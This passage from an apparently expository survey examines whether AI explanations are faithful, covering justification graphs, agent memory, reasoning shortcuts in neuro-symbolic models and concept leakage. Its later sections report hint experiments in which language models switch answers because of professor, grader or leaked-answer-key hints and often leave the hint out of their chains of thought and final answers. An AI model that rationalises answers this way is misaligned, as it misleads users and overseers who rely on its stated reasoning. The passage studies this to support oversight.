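The solver can also change a correct answer from the model into a wrong one. In another example, the model correctly labeled false the statement that river deltas could always provide fresh water. However, it assigned high confidence to the statements that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the first label to true. Since the solver doesn't alter the model's weights, the model would presumably still label the statement false if asked directly. The finished graph explains why REFLEX labeled the statement true,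 but not why the model itself labeled it false.

Kassner and colleagues describe the graph as faithful to the overall system's reasoning, but they make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. The graph can show that REFLEX accepted the statement about the puddle because of two other statements, but not why the model accepted those. It may have learned them from a textbook, or the wording of the question may have affected its answer. Logical proofs that start from a neural network's output for an image likewise don't explain why the network produced that output.

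The consistency scores from before the solver ran provide evidence about the model itself. In roughly one in eight cases where the model accepted a rule's premises, it did not accept the conclusion, so those premises had not led it to believe the conclusion. In the other cases it accepted both, but this does not show that it believed the conclusion because of the premises. A model may accept both "a giraffe is a mammal" and "giraffes give live birth" because it learned each separately.

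A single chain taken from the graph is incomplete even as an account of the combined system. The solver weighs all the statements and rules together, and REFLEX then discards the rules that conflict with the final labels. To predict whether the answer would change without a given premise, a reader would need the original graph and all its weights.

### Justification graphs as agent memory

Recent work uses these graphs to maintain the long-term memory of agents. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Doyle's design. It proposes a memory for whole organisations that extracts single facts from emails and reports and stores conclusions that combine several of them. In the paper's example, four facts suggest that a charity should partner with a consortium in Kenya to gain access to a foundation's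 climate programme. If someone withdraws a report that the conclusion depends on, and no other justification for it remains, the memory retracts the conclusion.

The memory can also add justifications after the model has written a conclusion, so the conclusion's current support may include reports that arrived later. Because the memory stores when and how it added each justification, a reader can tell the original grounds from later support.

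In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such links improve an agent's answers. Suppose an agent has stored that a user lives in Sydney, made an assumption about the user's commute from this, and used that assumption in an earlier plan. When the user moves to San Francisco, PACMI marks the address as superseded, the assumption as needing verification, and the plan as useful only for questions about the past. It keeps the old text, so the agent can still say where the user used to live.

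Wang and colleagues wrote 100 cases, each with six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. PACMI answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly, against 271 for the best of five other memory designs. But the links contributed little to this result. When they switched off the step that passes changes along the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). A separate check that warns the model when a question is based on an outdated fact mattered far more. Without it, errors on the 100 questions of that type rose from 3 to 50.

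This is probably because the model could usually see the new evidence. PACMI showed it up to five entries per question, and these included the new evidence 98.7% of the time. If a log listed a label on the commuting assumption as the reason for a correct answer, the model could often have answered correctly without that label. The benchmark also supplied the correct links, so it did not test whether a model can find them.

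Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a second team with the same lead author, address that problem in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. They describe StateGraph, which recovers links from an agent's past conversations. In their example, the agent believes that a user is free on Friday afternoon and that a review at 3 pm is therefore feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This directly contradicts the first belief, but the agent will cancel the review only if it has a link showing that the second belief depends on the first.

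For each possible link, StateGraph prompts a language model to judge whether the second belief would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. It labels the link strict if the second belief would no longer hold. If the first belief later becomes invalid, StateGraph withdraws the second only after checking that it has no other support.

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they had written. Their main measure was an F1 score, which is high only if a system withdraws most of the beliefs it should and few others. StateGraph scored 79.5%, against 64.3% for their version of CUPMem, an earlier system. Its lead was 6.9 points when the affected belief was one link away and 26.0 points at three or more links. Without the question about each link, StateGraph's score fell to 65.9%, and the rate at which it wrongly withdrew beliefs rose from 5.2%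 to 19.0%. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and had only 10 to 15 cases at each distance.

Recovering the links was harder. StateGraph's initial search found 62.5% of the correct links, and the final set had an F1 score of 61.7%. Wang and colleagues warn that the same model judges the type of each link, whether the belief would survive, and whether other support exists, so one mistake could affect all three judgements.

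The question about each link is also a weaker test than it sounds, because the model only judges whether one statement supports another. Nobody removes the first statement to see what the model then believes. The model could correctly judge that the review needs the user to be free and still recommend the review after learning about the flight.

### Withdrawing a premise as a test

If a graph correctly shows what a belief depends on, removing a premise should remove the beliefs that rest only on it and leave those with other support. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether language models behave this way, using ten open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The strongest current models might do better.

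In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if no candidate has priority, the one with the highest score. For example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. After the model chooses B, the experimenters withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still correct because B has the highest score. In matching cases, another candidate has the highest score, so withdrawing the statement should change the answer.

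Park and colleagues also adapted three existing question sets: bAbI, which requires keeping track of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which require logical inference. After the withdrawal, the models either answered directly or first wrote a brief reason. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | First answer | Should keep it: direct | Should keep it: with reason | Should change it: direct | Should change it: with reason |
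|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the priority task, the models usually gave up B when they should have, but they also gave it up in about half the cases where it was still correct. The 93.1% therefore supports the record "B, because B has priority" less than it seems to. One model, Qwen3-14B, was right every time the answer should have changed but only 17.1% of the time when it should have stayed the same. A model would produce much the same pattern if it took the withdrawal as an instruction to exclude B and then chose the better of the other two. Some of the models' written reasons appeared to contain this mistake.

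Testing only cases where the answer should change can therefore make a model look more responsive to evidence than it is. Doyle's program would pass both kinds of case. It would drop the justification based on priority and then justify choosing B on the grounds that B has the highest score and "someone has priority" is OUT.

The opposite failure is to keep an answer after its only recorded support has been withdrawn. This may mean that the answer never depended on the stated premise, or that the model had another reason that the record left out. But it can also happen when the record was faithful to the first answer, because the withdrawn statement and the first answer are both still in the conversation and may influence the second answer.

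Park and colleagues tried to separate these influences by stopping the last position of the input from drawing directly on earlier parts of the conversation. In priority cases where the answer should have stayed the same, blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9 points. This suggests that the evidence mattered more than the first answer, but the other tasks showed no consistent pattern. Information can also reach the last position indirectly, through unblocked parts of the text.

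Instructing the models to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Further training on the priority task raised accuracy in these cases to at least 98.8% for all five models that received it. The same training improved accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on average, so the models may have learned the pattern of one task rather than how to check the remaining evidence in general.

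A cleaner test would start a new conversation in which the premise never appears. If a model given only the rule and the scores chooses B, it can use the scores, and its mistake after the premise is withdrawn comes from how it handles the withdrawal. The same method could check StateGraph's links by leaving out the statement that the user is free on Friday, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the model still classifies the review as feasible.

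## Logical proofs that rest on a neural network's perceptions

A neuro-symbolic predictor answers questions about raw input, such as a photograph, in two stages. A neural network first turns the input into concepts, which are named properties like "pedestrian" or "red light". Explicit rules then derive the answer, called the label, from those concepts. Because people wrote the rules, the predictor can attach a short proof to each answer, much as MYCIN could list the rules it had run. But MYCIN got many of its starting facts from a physician, and a neuro-symbolic predictor gets its starting facts from the neural network.

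### From image to concepts to label

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified driving task. The input is a dashboard camera image, and the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and may go otherwise. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.2. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this type, calculates the probability of each label by adding up the probabilities of the combinations of concepts that lead to it. The car may go only if both the pedestrian and the red light are absent. If the two concepts are treated as independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

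The second stage computes its output through the proof. Anyone with the rule and the two probabilities can repeat the calculation, and changing the probability of "red light" from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.28, as the rule implies. But the proof starts from the concept "red light" and does not describe how the network got 0.9 from the pixels.

Some neuro-symbolic systems use logical rules only during training. Semantic Loss, for example, penalises a network when its concepts and label break the rules. After training, the network produces the label directly. Someone could still write a proof that leads from the concepts to the label, but it would not describe how the network reached the label.

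Developers usually train these predictors on inputs and correct labels alone, because annotating the concepts is expensive. In the driving task, each image has a "stop" or "go" label, but no label for whether it shows a pedestrian. The network must learn the concept "pedestrian" from whether the car should stop.

### Pedestrians and red lights

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a predictor gives the right labels and obeys the rules, but its concepts do not mean what their names suggest. For example, a network might swap the two driving concepts, so that it outputs "red light" for a pedestrian and "pedestrian" for a red light. There are four possible cases:

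| In the image | Network's concepts | Action taken | Correct action | Premises of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | True |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | False |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | False |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | True |

The car acts correctly every time, so checking its actions under this rule cannot reveal that the network has swapped pedestrians and red lights. More training images would not prevent the swap, even if they covered every combination of the two. When exactly one of them is present, the proof is valid but starts from a false premise. For example, if there is a pedestrian but no red light, the proof is "there is a red light, therefore stop".

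When an image contains both a pedestrian and a red light, the premises are true, but the network derived each one from the wrong object. If someone removed the pedestrian from the image, a reader of the proof would expect the concept "pedestrian" to disappear and "red light" to remain. Instead, "red light" would disappear and "pedestrian" would remain. The record therefore misdescribes what its premises depended on, even though every statement in it is true.

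Swapping the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and the ambulance drives on. Formal verification can fail in a similar way. Engineers might prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but because red lights activate that concept, the proof would show that the car stops for red lights, not for pedestrians.

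The swap is one of many shortcuts. Three of the four combinations lead to "stop", and the network can mistake any of these three for any other without changing the action. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning concepts, of which 26 are wrong. In one of them, the network outputs "red light" alone whenever the scene contains a pedestrian, a red light or both. In general, a label that can come from *M* combinations of concepts multiplies the number of possible assignments by *M* to the power *M*.

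### When the rules determine the concepts

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat reasoning shortcuts as a puzzle of matching a network's outputs to concept names. A mapping is valid if it satisfies all the rules, and any valid mapping other than the intended one is a shortcut. The rules and labels determine the intended concepts only if the intended mapping is the only valid one. Most of the analysis assumes that each name is used exactly once.

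Suppose a network has sorted images of handwritten digits into four groups, A, B, C and D, which should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training examples establish only that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. One pair of groups must be 0 and 3 and the other must be 1 and 2, but the examples don't determine which pair is which, or the order within either pair. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid mappings, the intended one and seven shortcuts. If B is labelled 1, then C must be 2, but A and D can still be 0 and 3 or 3 and 0. Labelling A as well leaves only the intended mapping.

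Checking whether any two names can trade places does not find every shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing this check is necessary for a unique mapping but not sufficient. Their counterexample has three groups, A, B and C, which should stand for 0, 1 and 2. The rules are that B comes one after A and C comes one after B, where counting returns to 0 after 2. The intended mapping (0, 1, 2) satisfies these rules, but so do (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but rotating all three does not. In this example, one concept label is enough to determine the other two.

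The driving rule has a symmetry of the first kind, because it treats pedestrians and red lights identically. Marconato and colleagues suggest breaking the symmetry by adding a rule that red and green lights never appear together. If the training images include a pedestrian near a green light, a network that had swapped the two concepts would output "red light" and "green light" together and break the new rule. This isn't always possible. When the task is to add two digits, for instance, the rule is addition, and changing it would change the task.

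A network might also divide its probability between concepts, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem that covers such cases. If there are no shortcuts in which the network assigns definite concepts to each image, every predictor that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that a predictor cannot fit a label better by spreading its probability over combinations of concepts that lead to different labels. DeepProbLog meets the last condition.

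Checking for shortcuts can take a lot of computation. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative mapping proves that a shortcut exists and is quick to check, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there are none. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of concept labels that would remove them is NP-hard.

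The search took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks, though it stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts. Even when each name could be used only once, just two tasks had no shortcuts. Two had one each, two had several thousand, and two driving tasks reached the limit. Takemura and colleagues used only a few artificial examples for the driving tasks, so a full training set might rule out many of those shortcuts. They removed every shortcut from one driving task, but this took 21 concept labels, one for each of the network's outputs.

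### How often networks learn shortcuts

These counts show which shortcuts are possible but not which ones a network will learn. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, trained DeepProbLog with the correct rules but without concept labels. They measured F1 scores for its predicted labels and concepts, reported here on a scale from 0 to 1.

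| Task | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Decide whether the sum of two digits is odd | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Sort images of simple objects into three classes | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The addition task has no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately, and the network did learn the right digits. The second task has many shortcuts. For example, a network can label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Given images of an 8 and a 3, it would produce the proof "0 + 1 is odd", which has the right conclusion but misidentifies both digits.

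A model that has to learn the rules as well as the concepts has far more ways to go wrong. With digits from 0 to 4, the odd-or-even task has 64 shortcuts when the rules are fixed and about 100,000 when they are learned. Concept bottleneck models are one type of model that learns both. They pass all information through a layer of named concepts, from which a simple final layer produces the label.

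Bortolotti and colleagues trained one of these models on pairs of digits that never had an even digit followed by an odd one. Its labels had an F1 of 0.99 on new images of the kinds of pairs it was trained on, but only 0.01 on even-odd pairs. The model may have represented odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracted the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 for even-odd pairs. Providing all the concept labels raised F1 on even-odd pairs only to 0.40. F1 reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the final layer on correct concepts paired with correct labels.

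### Reducing shortcuts

An easy precaution is to make the network process each object separately. Suppose the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ. A network that processes both digits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it processes each digit separately, only one remains, in which it labels every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a partial set may achieve little. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) used a digit-addition task that included only some combinations of digits. With every 4 and every 9 labelled, DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 0.01. Adding a training term that encouraged the network to use all its concepts raised this to 0.96. This remedy may fail for other systems, as the same combination reached only 0.31 with Semantic Loss.

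Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method uses prototypes. The network represents each image as a point in a mathematical space, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. The network classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. This ties each concept to those examples throughout training, while the rules continue to refine it.

With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 on the addition task from 0.04 to 0.96. An ordinary network trained first on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies reached only 0.55. On a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised F1 from 0.25 to 0.94, but an ordinary network trained first in this way reached 0.91, so most of the gain came from the labelled images rather than the prototypes. Prototypes also depended on having an example of every concept. On the shapes task, F1 fell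 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image and to 0.42 when two had none.

The results were much weaker on real driving images. With 126 annotated images, F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the reported spread was about 0.15, so the improvement may not be real. The network merged far fewer distinct concepts into one, but a proof based on concepts this inaccurate would still often start from a false premise.

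*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) changes how rules guide training by storing them in a matrix and matching each network output to one logical statement. When the network breaks a rule, the training signal goes directly to the outputs responsible. One of the paper's tasks has no labelled images of the digit 6, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, and it then never learns what a 6 looks like.

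Another task provides only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2, and 4 as 3 still gets all four right. Takemura and Inoue found that their method significantly reduced both kinds of shortcut compared with earlier methods, but the rules may explain part of the reduction. In their worked example, the rule for a sum of 5 requires the network to read the first image as a 2 and the second as a 3. This directly excludes the wrong reading, much as concept labels would.

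Developers without concept labels can look for shortcuts by training several predictors and comparing their concepts. In the driving task, one network might swap pedestrians and red lights while another does not. If both output the right actions but label the same scene with different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching labels are weaker evidence that neither has, because several networks may learn the same shortcut.

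Even a network that identifies concepts accurately may rely on their surroundings to do so, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. If it detects pedestrians mainly by the zebra crossings they walk on, a reader cannot tell this from the proof.

### Information hidden in a concept's value

Concept bottleneck models have another problem, called leakage. A network usually outputs a concept as a number between 0 and 1, and that number can carry information about things other than the named concept. The final layer is also learned, so it can use this information.

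Suppose a model decides whether to refer patients with moles to a specialist. Its record lists one concept, "irregular border", as present whenever the network's output for that concept is above 0.5. In the training data, photographs taken at hospitals showed more cancers than those taken by family doctors, so the network learned to output 0.9 for an irregular mole photographed at a hospital and 0.6 for an equally irregular one photographed by a family doctor. The final layer refers patients only if this output is above 0.8.

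Two patients with equally irregular moles would then have the same record, "irregular border: present", but only one would get a referral. The record describes both moles accurately, so the concepts haven't been swapped, but it omits the source of the photograph. Adding the values 0.9 and 0.6 would show a difference, but a doctor would probably conclude that one border was harder to see.

Developers can test for leakage by rounding each value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. If decisions change, the final layer was using more than the presence or absence of each concept. Some of that extra information may be legitimate, since a value of 0.6 could also reflect real doubt about a blurred border. To distinguish leakage from doubt, a tester could keep the mole the same and change only the features that reveal where the photograph was taken.

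Leakage can still occur after rounding. A model with many concepts could encode extra information in a pattern of zeros and ones, for example by marking an irrelevant concept as present in every hospital photograph. Accurate concept labels would help expose this, because the marked concept would often be absent from the image.

### Derivations written afterwards and derivations that compute the answer

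Developers can also train a second network to write the derivation. Suppose one network has learned to infer new facts from a university's database and infers that Ada is an employee. The second network receives the database and this fact, and writes that Ada teaches algebra, that everyone who teaches a course is an employee, and that Ada is therefore an employee. Its developers trained it on derivations from a conventional reasoning program, and it reproduces 95 of 100 test derivations.

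That score measures how well the second network matches the reference derivations. It provides no evidence about how the first network inferred the fact, because the second network receives no information about that computation. If the developers replaced the first network with one that predicted from email addresses who was an employee, the second would write the same derivation for Ada.

In the opposite design, a program computes the answer by carrying out the recorded steps. Suppose someone asks a language model the price of a ferry trip for two adults and a 13-year-old. The model writes instructions to look up the adult fare of 12 and the child fare of 7, double the adult fare, and add the child fare. A conventional program follows the instructions and returns 31. If a tester changes the adult fare in the record to 15, the program returns 37. As with a database query, the record is faithful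 about the calculation because the program runs the record to get the answer.

However, the record does not explain why the model chose those steps. The model assumed that a 13-year-old counts as a child, that this price list applied, and that the family did not need return tickets. Correct arithmetic in the program does not show that these assumptions were sensible, or that the model made them for good reasons.

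The model could even have produced the answer before choosing the steps. If the user mentioned paying 31 last time, the model might have chosen the child fare because it led to that total. The program would still compute the answer from the recorded steps, but the choice of steps would be a rationalisation. To test this, someone could remove only the remark about the earlier price and see whether the model still chooses the child fare.

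## Experiments that change the input and check whether the written reasoning says so

The ferry test removes a cue that may have influenced the model. In most experiments on written reasoning, researchers instead add a cue and, if the answer changes, check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

### The hint test

The usual version has four steps:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
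2. They ask again with a hint that favours another option, for example by saying that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. They count how many chains of thought in these cases acknowledge the hint.

Since only the hint has changed, a change in the model's answer from B to C is evidence that the answer depended on the hint. If the chain of thought gives only chemical reasons for C and never mentions the professor, it leaves out something that determined the answer.

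Suppose researchers add a hint to each of 100 questions. The answer moves to the hinted option in 40 cases, and 10 of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint, so the acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 answers don't move, but 24 of those chains of thought mention the hint anyway, usually to reject it. Counting mentions across all 100 cases would give 34%, but 24 of those 34 mentions would concern hints that didn't change the answer.

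The researchers could also report that in 30 of the 100 cases, the hint changed the answer and the written reasoning didn't mention it. Those cases make up 30% of all answers and 75% of the answers the hint changed. Readers can use the 75% to judge how far to trust the reasoning when a hint has changed the answer, and the 30% to estimate how often they would see such an answer.

Chance also affects the rate, because a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. If repeating the questions without hints changed 4 answers to the hinted options, the hints would account for only about 36 of the 40 changes. The rate would then be 10/36, or 28%, provided all 10 acknowledgements came from those 36.

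### Results up to 2025

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the ordering.

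In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues then tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reported a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same reasoning training.

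The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 suggests that reasoning training can make models acknowledge hints more often. But DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in one study and 59% in the other, so the rate depends on the hints and the scoring method as well as the model.

### Twelve models in 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions, ranging from the humanities to graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method searched each chain of thought for telltale phrases and sent only those with none to a panel of three other models.

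| Hint | What it told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Data tags list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
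| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A sixth hint, which moved the target option to first place, changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these rates.

The two methods differ most when the hint is the professor's opinion. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that the professor favours C, says it will work the problem out independently, and then argues for C. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet 4 could classify the reasoning as not relying on the professor. Counting mentions alone will therefore tend to overstate how often the reasoning discloses a hint's influence. Young did not have people label a sample of cases, so it is unclear which method is more accurate.

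By Sonnet 4's count, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, 89.9%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 84.9%. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest, 39.7%, and the other nine models ranged from 56.3% to 81.0%. Model size predicted the rate poorly, but the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models had higher rates than the older ones. The figures do not support Young's claim that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh by Sonnet 4's count (68.3%) and first by the other method (98.9%), while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth.

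Acknowledgement rates count only the runs where a hint changed the answer, so they don't show how often unacknowledged changes occur across all hinted runs. Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher acknowledgement rate than Seed-1.6-Flash, but hints changed its answer in 44.6% of runs, against 22.4% for Seed. Multiplying each figure by the share of changed answers where the model didn't acknowledge the hint gives roughly 14% of hinted runs for both models.

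DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Separating these effects would require changing one at a time.

Young also searched for hint-related words in the chain of thought and in the final answer shown to the user. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually get no sign of the hint.

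All of Young's hints were wrong, so the results may not apply to helpful ones. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, tests with wrong hints will overstate how often written reasoning mentions the useful cues in ordinary prompts.

### Whether silence means unfaithfulness

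Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A network carries out many computations at once, and any short text must omit most of them. A chain of thought might omit the hint but correctly describe other steps that helped produce the answer, and the test would still count it as unfaithful.

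They first ran the hint test on three small models and found silent reasoning in at least 80% of the changed answers. They then applied other measures to the silent cases. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model had been using the text. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the experiments, and in 60% in one. Another trains the model to forget a single reasoning step, and the model then answers the question again without a chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

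Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. This requires mixing prompts and chains of thought from different runs. Suppose a model gives option C the following probabilities:

| Prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

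The hint's direct effect, measured with the chain of thought unchanged, is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Its indirect effect, measured by changing only the chain of thought, is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning never acknowledged the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when data tags gave away the answer. The indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the hinted option, as they had the correct options in earlier examples.

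These results show that silent reasoning can affect the answer, but they do not show that it is faithful. A rationalisation written to support C would also make C more likely when pasted into a prompt without the hint, even though it does not mention that the hint led the model to C.

Their last measure, faithful@*k*, is less convincing. It estimates the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought mentions the hint, when all of them end in the hinted answer to the same question. With the professor hint, this chance came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16, but it stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with *k* as a sign that models often leave the hint out for lack of room. But the chance has to rise with *k* if some chains of thought mention the hint and others don't. If a model mentioned it at random 10% of the time, the chance of at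 least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

They reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but the rates for data tags and black squares barely rose. A very low starting rate could also explain this, because a model that mentioned a hint 0.1% of the time would have only a 1.6% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Users also normally read only one chain of thought.

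The automatic judge was another weakness. It found only 31% of the chains of thought that human labelers had marked as acknowledging the hint, so some of the cases it counted as not acknowledging the hint actually did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on cases that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argue that any notable amount is still a dangerous risk. Their requirement that a record disclose every critical cause supports a stronger reply. The hint test counts only cases where adding the hint changed the answer, so a record that omits the hint omits a critical cause. Someone who read reasoning that didn't mention the professor's opinion would expect the model to choose C without it, and would be wrong. The record is therefore unfaithful about what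 the answer depended on, even if some of its steps contributed. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that a 25% acknowledgement rate does not mean the other 75% of chains of thought are wrong throughout.

### Tests without planted answers

Questions rarely contain a hint that names an answer. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change by inserting a single adjective or adverb. They checked whether the answer changed and whether the model's explanation contained the new word. An explanation that repeated the whole question would always contain it, so they also counted mentions of words that had not changed the answer. Their score is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether it appeared in the explanation.

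For example, suppose researchers insert 1,000 words and 100 of them change the answer. One model's explanations contain the inserted word 80% of the time, whether or not it changed the answer. If we count only the words that changed the answer, this model scores 80%, but the correlation between a word changing the answer and appearing in the explanation is zero. Another model's explanations contain 40 of the 100 words that changed the answer and 45 of the 900 that didn't. It scores only 40% on the same count, but the correlation is 0.38, so its explanations are more informative about what affected the answer.

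Young's rates cover only hints that changed the answer, so they lack this comparison. A model that commented on every hint would score very well in the phrase search, even if its comments didn't indicate which hints had changed its answer.

Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found higher correlations in larger models. Many of the differences between models trained to follow instructions and those that weren't were due to the length of their explanations. Longer explanations mention more of the input words, whether or not those words affect the output.

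Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictory answers to mirrored questions. For instance, a researcher could ask whether the Elbe is longer than the Loire and, in a separate conversation, whether the Loire is longer than the Elbe. If the model says yes both times, at least one chain of thought reaches a false conclusion. A random error could explain a single contradiction. But if the model keeps saying yes to both questions over repeated trials, something other than the rivers' lengths, such as a tendency to agree, is probably affecting its answers. A chain of thought that discusses only the lengths would omit that influence.

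Sometimes the text alone reveals the problem. Barez and colleagues describe a kind of error that Arcuschin and colleagues found in mathematical reasoning. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 when adding up the sides, without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps would give the wrong total, so the model must have obtained 13 in some way that the text does not describe. Arcuschin and colleagues also found nonsensical simplifications in correct solutions to hard competition problems.

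### Predicting behaviour from the stated reason

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model does when the input changes. Suppose a model recommends a hotel, with the explanation that it is close to the station. A person or a second model uses this explanation to predict what the first model would do if the hotel were 5 km away, or if it were equally close but had no restaurant. The researchers then give the original model the altered descriptions and compare its answers with the predictions.

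Unlike the hint test, this test can catch a false reason even when no one knows the true one in advance. If the model still recommends the hotel at 5 km and at 10 km, the distance probably did not matter. Researchers also need to know how well someone could predict the answers without the explanation. If the recommendation stays the same in 40 of 50 altered cases, someone who always predicts "no change" will be right 40 times, so an explanation that raises this to 42 adds very little.

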